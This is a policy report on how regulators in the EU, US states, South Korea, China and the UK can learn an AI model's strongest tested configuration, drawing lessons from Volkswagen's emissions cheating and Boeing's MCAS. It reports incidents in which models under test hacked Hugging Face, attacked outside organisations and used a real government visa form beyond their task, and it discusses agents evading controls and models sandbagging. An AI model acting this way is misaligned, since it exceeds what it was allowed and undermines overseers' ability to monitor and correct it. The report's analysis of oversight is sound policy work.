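| Technique | Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | OpenAI (GPT-5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
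|---|---|---|---|
| More inference compute or attempts | Flexible token limits in hacking tests; five attempts in a virology test | Twelve attempts at hacking challenges; repeated runs in AI research tests | 10 to 50 attempts in hacking tests; 50 retries in tests for deception |
| Scaffold | Hacking tests | Used, but tests not specified | Hacking, AI research and deception tests |
| Tools | Hacking and weapons tests | Hacking tests | Hacking tests |
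| Helpful-only version | Weapons tests | Used, but tests not specified | None listed |

The institute recorded no mention of elicitation by Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. This doesn't show that the five companies did poor testing or that any of them broke the rules. Meta had refused to sign the code, and both its Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 came out before the Act's duties for such models began in August 2025. A signatory may also tell the AI Office a great deal that it leaves out of its public documents.

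The three fuller accounts are also limited. OpenAI disclosed that it had used scaffolds and helpful-only versions "where relevant", but not in which tests, so a reader couldn't tell which configuration produced a given score. Measure 7.3 should remove that ambiguity from the confidential reports, because it requires an explanation for each evaluation. Only the AI Office and the developers know whether it has done so in practice.

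### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with developers as the Commission's preferred first step and formal powers as a fallback.

The Commission used its formal powers within weeks, though sources disagree on the exact date. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies, dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A legal briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is much more likely, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about enforcement that Henna Virkkunen, the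 commissioner in charge, published that weekend. The Commission confirmed the requests to the press on 1 September, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

More than 30 companies received requests. Virkkunen later said that about ten developers of the most advanced models got questions on safety and about twenty companies got them on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies had received requests. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluators should test a model.

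Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the safety questions covered protection against theft, the access companies give outside evaluators, their response to the evaluators' recommendations and the monitoring of models after release. The question about access is the most relevant to configurations, but public accounts of the requests don't mention a question about a model's most capable configuration.

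Over the summer, OpenAI models under test hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations during its own tests. In early November, the Commission sent both companies further questions about these incidents. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

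Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A duty to disclose known configurations would likewise miss anything the developers don't know about.

A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg in early December that the Commission had so far only requested information. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* also cites unnamed sources who say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Act has exemptions for research, but the sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A case on those grounds might help settle how far the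 Act applies to what developers do with models internally.

The AI Office's ability to check what it receives is still limited. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which several civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and call for the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The Commission is working on secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). A staff shortage may delay this work. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people worked on AI safety before enforcement began, whereas the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had wanted 100 in the safety unit.

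### South Korea, China and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Companies whose systems took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold, must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and send the results to the science ministry. These duties resemble those in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, but they have no equivalent of the EU's code of practice to support them. The Act itself sets no standard for how thoroughly companies must draw out a system's capabilities, so a company could assess its public product in good faith and file a report that leaves out a much stronger configuration.

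China's main rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment, and its provider must register the underlying algorithm with the authorities. The official tests focus on what the service produces, including how reliably it refuses forbidden questions. They therefore examine a model with its safeguards on, which makes them poorly suited to showing a regulator the model's full capabilities. The rules exempt companies that develop or use such models without offering them to the public, so they don't cover internal deployment.

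The United Kingdom has no equivalent law, and AISI tests models by agreement with their developers. It has still had access to configurations that the public can't use. Wright (2026) reports in *AI Round-Up* that AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July with the filters that normally detect and block hacking switched off. Through this test and the two Mythos Preview checkpoints, AISI has seen some of what a disclosure duty would cover, but the developers choose which versions to share and could stop at any time.

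## What do American rules already require?

American rules require less detail about each model than the EU's code does, but they cover internal models sooner. Three states have passed laws requiring large developers to regularly summarise the catastrophic risks from their own use of frontier models. None of these laws requires a developer to identify its strongest known configuration or to explain how thoroughly it tested a model. At the federal level, developers share models with government testers voluntarily, and a White House demand for incident reports has no clear legal basis.

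### Three similar state laws

The first state law on frontier AI was California's *SB 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor of Illinois signed a third law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that California and New York require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. Illinois closely follows both. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, since the leading developers will run their models in all three.

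The laws apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as South Korea's. The count includes later fine-tuning but not the computing power used to run the model. Heron's developer could therefore use a hundred times as much computing power to run the model without bringing it closer to the threshold. Most duties fall on "large" developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers of frontier models must publish basic facts about those models and report serious incidents.

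All three laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
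|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Who receives confidential summaries | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
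| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

### What developers must publish

Each large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about the risks and how it manages its own use of its models. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security if published.

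The laws don't mention scaffolds, inference compute or test settings. SB 53 uses the word "elicit" only in its definition of an incident, where it refers to tests designed to provoke deceptive behaviour. Heron's transparency report could therefore state that the model failed most hacking tasks and omit that each attempt had stopped after five minutes.

A new scaffold may not trigger a new report, because each developer defines "substantially modified" in its own framework. Heron's developer could limit the definition to changes in the weights. It could then sell a much stronger agent built on the same weights without publishing another report.

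The laws treat a model as deployed once a third party can use it, unless the main purpose of that access is to develop or evaluate the model. This definition covers Heron's public chatbot and paid agent, but not the research agent or the helpful-only test version. It probably also covers a model offered only to selected cyberdefenders, as Anthropic's Mythos 5 was in June, because those customers use it in their work.

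The laws put some indirect pressure on developers to test thoroughly, because the states can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. If a developer commits in its framework to testing in very capable configurations, it has a legal duty to do so. But this also gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer vaguer commitments. A developer can also weaken its framework later, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

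The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose Heron's developer announced that the model couldn't break into a company network, although its engineers had recorded the research agent doing so. The state's attorney general could argue that the announcement was misleading. The developer might reply that it meant the version on sale. It would have a defence if the statement was reasonable under the circumstances and made in good faith.

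### Quarterly summaries of internal risk

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their frontier models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley, describes the same duty in New York. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) confirms that Illinois imposes it too.

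An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have gone further by making developers publish risk assessments of internal models. Amendments replaced publication with confidential summaries and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

Unlike most of the EU's requirements, this duty doesn't depend on a release. In California, a summary that covered Heron's research agent could be due within three months, even if the company never sold the newer checkpoint.

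But the summary may leave out almost everything about the configuration. SB 53 doesn't require it to identify the checkpoint, tools, scaffold or computing budget, or to include any test scores. Heron's developer could probably comply by writing that it had assessed the risks from internal use and found them low because it monitored the agents. The state would learn the company's conclusion, but not that its research agent ran on a newer checkpoint or how good the agent was at hacking.

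A developer only has to summarise the assessments it has carried out. Its framework must describe how it assesses internal risks, and the developer must follow that framework. But it decides how often to assess those risks and how thoroughly to test for them.

The focus on internal *use* is another limitation. The risks of internal use clearly include an agent evading the company's controls, but less clearly include what criminals could do with the same agent if they stole it, or what customers could do with it after a release. A developer could reasonably conclude that an excellent hacking model poses little risk while trusted employees are running it, and so might have no reason to describe its hacking skill.

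The states differ in how much control they have over the summaries. In California, a developer that doesn't want to report quarterly can specify another reasonable schedule, whereas in New York the office has to agree to it. New York's law also lets the office pass summaries to other government bodies. California's SB 53 expressly allows officials to send incident and whistleblower reports to the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. This could matter if California needed federal experts to interpret a worrying summary.

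New York and Illinois also require a large developer to file a "disclosure statement" before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The listed items concern the company's owners, addresses and contacts, not its models. New York's law adds that the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". On a generous reading, the office could use that phrase to ask about model configurations, but the rest of the section gives little sign that legislators intended this.

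### How much the states can check

SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no power to run a model or to demand the test results behind a developer's summary, so the office depends heavily on what the developer chooses to include. The European Commission has both powers under the AI Act.

*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), examines how California should carry out the law. It describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. It lists the level of detail in the frameworks among the early choices that will shape California's oversight for years. This choice matters especially for configurations, because a state can't hold a developer to a standard of elicitation that the developer's framework never mentions.

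The report also concludes that California will need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. That seems right, since the law relies much more on trust than on verification. One contributor has since joined Anthropic and another the Office of Emergency Services, so some of this thinking may reach the officials who read the summaries.

California may also change which models the law covers. Each year from 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department could propose counting inference compute as well as training compute. But it must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law applies to them and whether outsiders can check. Both would be difficult if the law's coverage of a model changed whenever someone ran it with more inference compute.

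Illinois requires more checking than the other two states. From January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 contained a similar duty starting in 2030, according to a State Assembly committee analysis, but the final law left it out.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as printed before final passage, gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and does not assess what the model can do. If Heron's framework promised tests in the company's best scaffold, an auditor could find from the test records that nobody had used the research agent's scaffold. Without that promise, the same records would show no violation.

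In that version of the bill, the state might not see everything the auditor finds. The developer sends officials a redacted copy of the audit report and may keep the redactions even when the officials ask for access.

### The federal reporting duty that ended in 2025

The federal government briefly imposed a broader reporting duty on AI developers. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ: Σχέδιο για την ασφάλεια των ισχυρών συστημάτων τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2024) describes how President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act to make developers share information about their systems, including safety test results, with the Commerce Department. The 1950 act gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

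The order covered a model even if safeguards stopped users from reaching its dangerous capabilities, so a developer couldn't avoid reporting by pointing out that its public chatbot refused harmful requests. But the order did not itself set a standard for how thoroughly the developer had to elicit those capabilities.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule.

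No general duty has replaced it. CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster, reported in September 2026 that a company that discovers alarming behaviour during testing may have no clear federal obligation to disclose it. Other laws apply if the discovery involves a data breach, harm to consumers or a material effect on investors. Publicly traded companies, for example, must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but a high score on an internal hacking test is not such an incident.

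### Voluntary federal testing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models under agreements with their developers. Developers often give it versions with reduced safeguards, so CAISI could see something like Heron's helpful-only version, which the state laws don't entitle officials to examine. As with AISI in Britain, the company decides what to share, and it could leave out the research agent's scaffold.

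An executive order of 2 June 2026 added a voluntary review that lasts up to 30 days and uses classified benchmarks. Officials completed the review's framework in August.

Because the benchmarks are secret, developers can't train their models for them, but it's also impossible for outsiders to judge whether the testers gave a model enough time and the right tools.

In June 2026 the administration also forced Anthropic to disable a new model, citing security concerns. *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* (Sy and Hudgins) calls the step unprecedented. It shows that the federal government can intervene without a general disclosure law, although such a law might give it better evidence for its decisions.

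In late September, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other technology companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. They committed to "four layers of controls and audits". CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that these include internal evaluations, outside audits and reviews by each company's board. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Under these arrangements, an outside auditor might learn about a company's strongest configuration without any regulator finding out.

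### The October demand for incident reports

In early October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model being tested had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the department's website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that form failed to load, it found and used the real one.

*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this incident prompted the first action by the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump had announced days earlier. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The task force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm.

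The Trump administration's AI task force demanded incident reporting in a statement to the news site Axios. According to Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026), the task force called reporting a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. The statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement, and public accounts of it don't identify a law that would make it binding. A week later, the task force was still considering mandatory reporting requirements, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). For now, the demand looks more like political pressure than an enforceable rule.

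American rules may change. The White House's AI task force has adopted its charter and put a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a reporting process (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It should give the president its recommendations by about February 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

Scott Kupor, the task force's vice chair, has suggested that the government will also want to check companies' safety claims itself. He discussed outside security audits and pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The News International's *How the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI safety* reports that legal experts doubt those laws will be easy to apply, because legislators did not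 write them with AI models in mind.

Even if the October demand were binding, the government would learn little about most configurations. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary guidance that three federal agencies published the day after the task force's first meeting. The guidance defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. It also covers near-misses and recommends that companies keep tamper-resistant logs, which could show investigators what configuration was running at the time.

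If Heron's research agent attacked an outside server during a test, that would be a control incident, but breaking into the test server as instructed would not be, even if the agent succeeded twice as often as any earlier configuration. A government that relied on incident reports would therefore tend to learn about a strong configuration only after something had gone wrong with it.

The threshold for mandatory reporting can also be very high. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials concluded that even the OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face didn't meet the state's threshold.

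### Bills in Congress

A federal bill proposed by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require AI developers to report certain dangerous capabilities even if no incident had occurred. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, the Commerce Department would decide which models were capable enough to be covered. Their developers would have seven days to report certain discoveries, including capabilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI on its own.

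Under this bill, if Heron's engineers found that a new scaffold let the model attack the software that runs a power grid, they would probably have to report it within a week, even if the agent had never left the company's computers. The bill comes closer to requiring disclosure of the strongest known configuration than any American rule now in force. But the developer would have to report that it had found a dangerous capability, not which configuration had produced its best result. A company that avoided difficult tests would also have less to report.

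Four senators from both parties introduced a more general transparency bill on 24 September. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, would enforce the bill's disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. The agency has experience with misleading claims, but it would probably need technical help to tell whether a company had tested a model in a strong configuration. CNA describes another Senate proposal that would let the commerce secretary seek evidence that developers are taking precautions against harm. Depending on the proposal's final wording, this could include evidence about internal models and how developers tested them.

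In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the draft would let the government block a model only if officials showed a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. They would struggle to do that without evidence from a strong configuration of the model. The draft would also override some state laws, which could affect the summaries of internal risk, but Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording.

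The states have allowed for federal rules. In California and New York, officials can accept an equivalent federal standard in place of the state's incident reports, but developers would still have to send the summaries. The Illinois bill, as printed before final passage, allows a suitable federal standard to replace the whole Act, as long as the standard requires equally strict audits.

### What each instrument covers

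None of these laws, agreements or proposals clearly entitles a regulator to see a developer's best recorded result on a named task. The table shows what each would reveal about Heron's set-ups.

| Instrument | Status | Public chatbot and paid agent | Internal research agent | Helpful-only test version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Published summary of risk assessments | Confidential summary of any assessment of risk from internal use | Nothing specific, unless the developer's framework promises such tests |
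| RAISE Act (New York) | In force from January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | In force from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Same as California, plus an audit of compliance | Same as California, plus an audit of compliance | Same as California, but an auditor could check any promised tests |
| CAISI agreements | Voluntary | Government testing | Testing only if the developer offers access | Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards |
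| Order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Review of up to 30 days | Review only if the developer offers access | Depends on what the developer submits |
| Federal demand of October 2026 | No known penalties or legal basis | Incidents | Incidents | Incidents |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | Incidents and dangerous capabilities, if the Commerce Department covers the model | Same as for the released versions | Same as for the released versions |

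## How do regulators of cars and aircraft find a product's worst-case setting?

American regulators have long required manufacturers to test cars and aircraft in their least favourable version or loading. Car manufacturers must also disclose any feature that changes how well the emission controls work. These rules work well for physical differences such as engine size and weight, but they failed when Volkswagen and Boeing used software to change how their products behaved and hid important details from regulators.

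### Choosing the worst car in a group

A manufacturer sells many slightly different versions of each car, so US rules sort them into test groups. Cars in a group must have the same number and arrangement of cylinders and engines of similar size, among other things, according to eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. Under the eCFR rule *Emission data vehicle selection*, the manufacturer must test the configuration in each group that it expects to have the worst exhaust emissions.

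The car with the highest emissions can differ by pollutant. Under one set of cold-weather standards, the manufacturer picks the car it expects to emit the most carbon monoxide and the car it expects to emit the most hydrocarbons. If these are different cars, it tests both.

The manufacturer makes the choice using "good engineering judgment", and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can ask it to explain its reasoning. The wider rules (eCFR, *General Compliance Provisions for Control of Air Pollution From New and In-Use* vehicles) also limit which options the test car must include. If the manufacturer expects more than a third of a car line in the group to have an option that could affect emissions, such as power steering, it must fit that option to the test car. It normally leaves out rarer options, apart from air conditioning.

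Owners and mechanics can change some engine settings after the sale, so the rules also cover settings that the manufacturer doesn't recommend. The rules exempt a setting as inaccessible if changing it would take more than half an hour or cost more than $20 in 1978 money (roughly $100 today). The exemption doesn't apply if a service manual explains how to make the change or if evidence shows that people are likely to make it. The EPA can overrule the manufacturer's view of what people can adjust and test the car at other settings.

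A similar rule could work for parts of an AI model's configuration. Rewriting Heron's system prompt or paying for a larger token budget is quick and cheap enough to count as a change an ordinary customer could make, but rebuilding the company's private research scaffold is not.

### Disclosing what changes outside the test

Even the worst car in a group goes through a standard laboratory test, running on rollers through a published pattern of speeds and stops, so a manufacturer could design a car that is clean only under those conditions. The rules therefore require manufacturers to disclose every "auxiliary emission control device". The term covers any part of the design, including software, that senses something such as temperature, speed or gear and uses it to turn on, delay, weaken or switch off the emission controls.

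Before it can sell the car, the manufacturer must list all these devices, state what each one senses and controls, and justify it. If a device makes the emission controls less effective, the manufacturer must also explain why it isn't an illegal "defeat device", meaning one that weakens the controls in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet. Exceptions include starting the engine, protecting the vehicle from damage, and conditions that the standard tests already cover, but not improving fuel economy.

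If the EPA investigates a design, the manufacturer must show, to the EPA's satisfaction, that the design doesn't unnecessarily weaken the emission controls in normal use, according to J. J. Keller Compliance Network's copy of the rules.

This list is a useful precedent because it describes each mechanism rather than every combination. Ten features that can each be on or off need only ten entries, although they combine in 1,024 ways. Heron's developer could list each filter, token limit, tool and effort setting that changes what the model can do. A regulator couldn't tell from the list which combination was strongest, but would know what to vary in its own tests. Like the EPA's list, it would depend on the honesty of the company submitting it.

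### How Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. They concluded that they couldn't meet the limits with a car that enough people would want to buy, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. So they wrote software that recognised the published test pattern. The emission controls worked properly during the test, but the software cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

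Computer scientists later found Volkswagen's cheating code in copies of the car software from the company's maintenance website and car enthusiasts' forums. UC San Diego's *Researchers find computer code that Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests* (2017) reports that the code checked conditions such as distance, speed and wheel position, and could store up to ten test profiles. It was labelled "acoustic condition", as if it controlled the sound of the engine. The team found information for evading tests in 400 of the 900 versions it examined. It also found a cruder method in the Fiat 500X, which ran its emission controls only for the first 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, about as long as many tests last.

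In 2014 Volkswagen also updated the software in cars it had already sold, adding a feature that used the angle of the steering wheel to recognise the test more reliably. The company told regulators and customers that the updates would improve durability and emissions.

### How road tests exposed the software

The discovery came from a small independent study, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014). The researchers put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in and around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. They rented two of the cars and got the third from a private owner, so no manufacturer could have prepared them for the test. They also had two of them tested in the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air regulator.

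| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the standard laboratory test | Nitrogen oxides on the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | No result reported | At or below the limit, except on a mountain route, where they were about 10 times the limit |

Cars A and B were Volkswagens. Road driving is harder on emission controls than the laboratory test in some ways, but the engines were already warm on the road, which should have lowered emissions. Thompson and colleagues had also checked their portable equipment against the laboratory's instruments. They limited their conclusions to these three cars, and they didn't know why the emissions were so high.

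The study was also cheap. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit that had seen similar gaps in Europe, funded it with an award of about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

Official checks had missed Volkswagen's defeat-device software for years. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) explains that manufacturers had to test cars again after production, while the EPA tested a few dozen a year in its own laboratory. Neither programme raised an alarm about Volkswagen. The European system, which relied more on government testing before sale, didn't find the software either. Regulators had good reason to look for such devices, since the EPA had accused Volkswagen of using one in 1973 and had accused several other manufacturers since.

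After the study, CARB and the EPA questioned Volkswagen for more than 18 months. The company responded with test results and presentations that made the problem look like an innocent technical fault. It admitted on 3 September 2015 that it had used a defeat device, according to CARB (2015).

EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports about 590,000 affected cars in the United States. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies, paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, and agreed to pay $1.5 billion in civil penalties. With earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion, the total is about $20 billion.

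A week after publicly accusing Volkswagen, the EPA sent manufacturers a letter telling them to expect extra tests under any conditions that drivers might normally meet (Bunker, 2015, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*). The letter didn't specify the tests, which made it much harder to program a car to recognise them. The EPA's rules already allowed such tests, so it didn't need a new law.

By early November, CARB's new screening tests had also produced evidence of defeat devices in Volkswagen's larger, 3.0-litre diesels (CARB, *Air Resources Board notifies Volkswagen about additional diesel engine violations*). Later that month, Volkswagen told the EPA that it had used a defeat device in every 3.0-litre diesel model it had sold in the United States since 2009. CARB also began testing other manufacturers' cars. Volkswagen's settlement required it to test its own cars on the road with the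 same type of portable equipment that had exposed its cheating.

### Testing aircraft at the critical loading

An airliner's handling depends heavily on its weight and where the weight is. Loading the aircraft far forward raises its stall speed and the force the pilot needs to lift the nose, while loading it far back makes it less stable. The worst-case loading therefore depends on what is being tested, much as the worst-case car depends on which pollutant is being measured.

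Federal rules require a large aircraft to meet each flight requirement at every appropriate combination of weight and centre of gravity for which the manufacturer wants approval. The manufacturer must investigate each probable combination unless it can reasonably infer the result from others. During a flight test, it must keep the weight, loading, speed and engine power close to the critical values for that test. Test crews often carry water tanks so they can shift the load.

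An aircraft manufacturer doesn't have to test every possible loading, because airlines can't legally load an aircraft outside the approved limits, which cover only what the manufacturer has shown to be safe. Car owners face no equivalent restriction on how hard they accelerate.

### How the 737 MAX's software gained authority

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. In some steep, fast turns, this made the controls feel lighter as the nose rose, which the rules don't allow. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Testing at extreme conditions had worked as intended, but Boeing's fix created a new hazard.

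In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. It needed two signals to activate: a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and strong acceleration, as in a tight turn. In early 2016, test flights revealed similar handling problems at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to those conditions and raised the maximum movement to 2.5 degrees. It also removed the acceleration requirement, so a fault in a single angle sensor could activate the system. MCAS could activate again after the pilots corrected it.

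The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing hadn't given the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's test-flight staff knew that MCAS now worked at low speed, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training told the inspector general that they didn't. Information about a dangerous configuration therefore needs to reach the people at the regulator who assess the risk.

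Boeing also had a strong commercial reason to play down MCAS. A House of Representatives investigation found that the company had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. According to prosecutors, he learned later that year that MCAS worked at low speeds but didn't tell the FAA's training group.

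MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a false reading from one sensor had activated MCAS repeatedly.

The criminal case ended without a conviction. In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States but agreed to drop the charge if the company met certain conditions. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. In 2022 a jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot, the only individual prosecutors charged. Prosecutors decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. Another agreement in 2025 spared Boeing a trial, and the judge dismissed the charge that November.

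Congress responded more directly in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers of large aircraft must now give the FAA details of any system that can change the flight path without a command from the pilots, including how it might fail. They must also report design changes that would materially alter what they have told the FAA. These requirements are much closer to configuration disclosure than the loading rules are, because they cover what the software can do and how that changes during development.

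### Would these methods work for AI models?

Car and aircraft engineers can usually predict how each variable will affect the result. A heavier car generally pollutes more, and a load further back makes an aircraft less stable. The effects of changing an AI model's configuration are much harder to predict. Splitting a token budget into several attempts, for example, helped some models and hurt others. A developer would often have to guess if asked which configuration it expected to be strongest, but it could look up its best recorded result.

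Like the loading limits, caps on use could narrow the search for a model's worst-case setting when the model runs on the developer's own computers. Heron's developer could cap the tokens and tools available for each task, test the paid agent at those caps, and promise not to exceed them without telling the regulator. A determined user might still get round the caps by splitting a job across several accounts. If someone stole the weights, or if the developer had published them, people could run the model without the caps.

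A standard test would also be useful, although AI has no equivalent of grams of pollution per kilometre. Regulators could at least require every developer to run the same tasks with the same budget, to make the results comparable. The Volkswagen case is a good argument for adding tests that developers can't predict. Such tests matter even more for AI, because a model might sandbag even if nobody programmed it to.

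Road tests worked because a car emits pollution whenever it drives, whatever its software reports, but an AI model's dangerous ability may never show in ordinary use. Watching Heron answer customers' emails wouldn't show how well it can attack a power grid. An independent tester would have to ask it to try, and would need a version that didn't refuse.

Outside testers would therefore have more trouble getting access than the West Virginia team did. Anyone can pay to use Heron's public chatbot or paid agent, but the filters would interfere with the test. Nobody outside the company can rent the research agent. Models with downloadable weights are the closest equivalent to a rented car, because outsiders can run them in any scaffold without the developer's help. For closed models, a regulator would need other ways to check what developers file.

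Cars and aircraft also change less often than AI models. A car manufacturer must notify the EPA before or when it puts a new configuration into production and describe the effect on emissions. If the EPA asks for more test data, the manufacturer normally has 30 days to supply it and must otherwise reverse the change. Heron's developer could reasonably do the same for a new checkpoint or a much larger token budget, but not for every edit to a system prompt. It would be more practical to use the threshold in the 2020 aviation law, which is a change that materially alters an earlier submission.

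Neither the car rule nor the aviation rule deals well with improvements made by people other than the manufacturer. American law covers some of these improvements, and Yacobucci notes that in 2013 the EPA accused two makers of car parts of selling defeat devices. But far more people build scaffolds for AI models, and many publish their work for free. If one of them found a stronger set-up, as an outside researcher did on CORE-Bench, the developer would have nothing to disclose until it learned of the set-up.

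## What happens when firms must declare hazards that only they know about?

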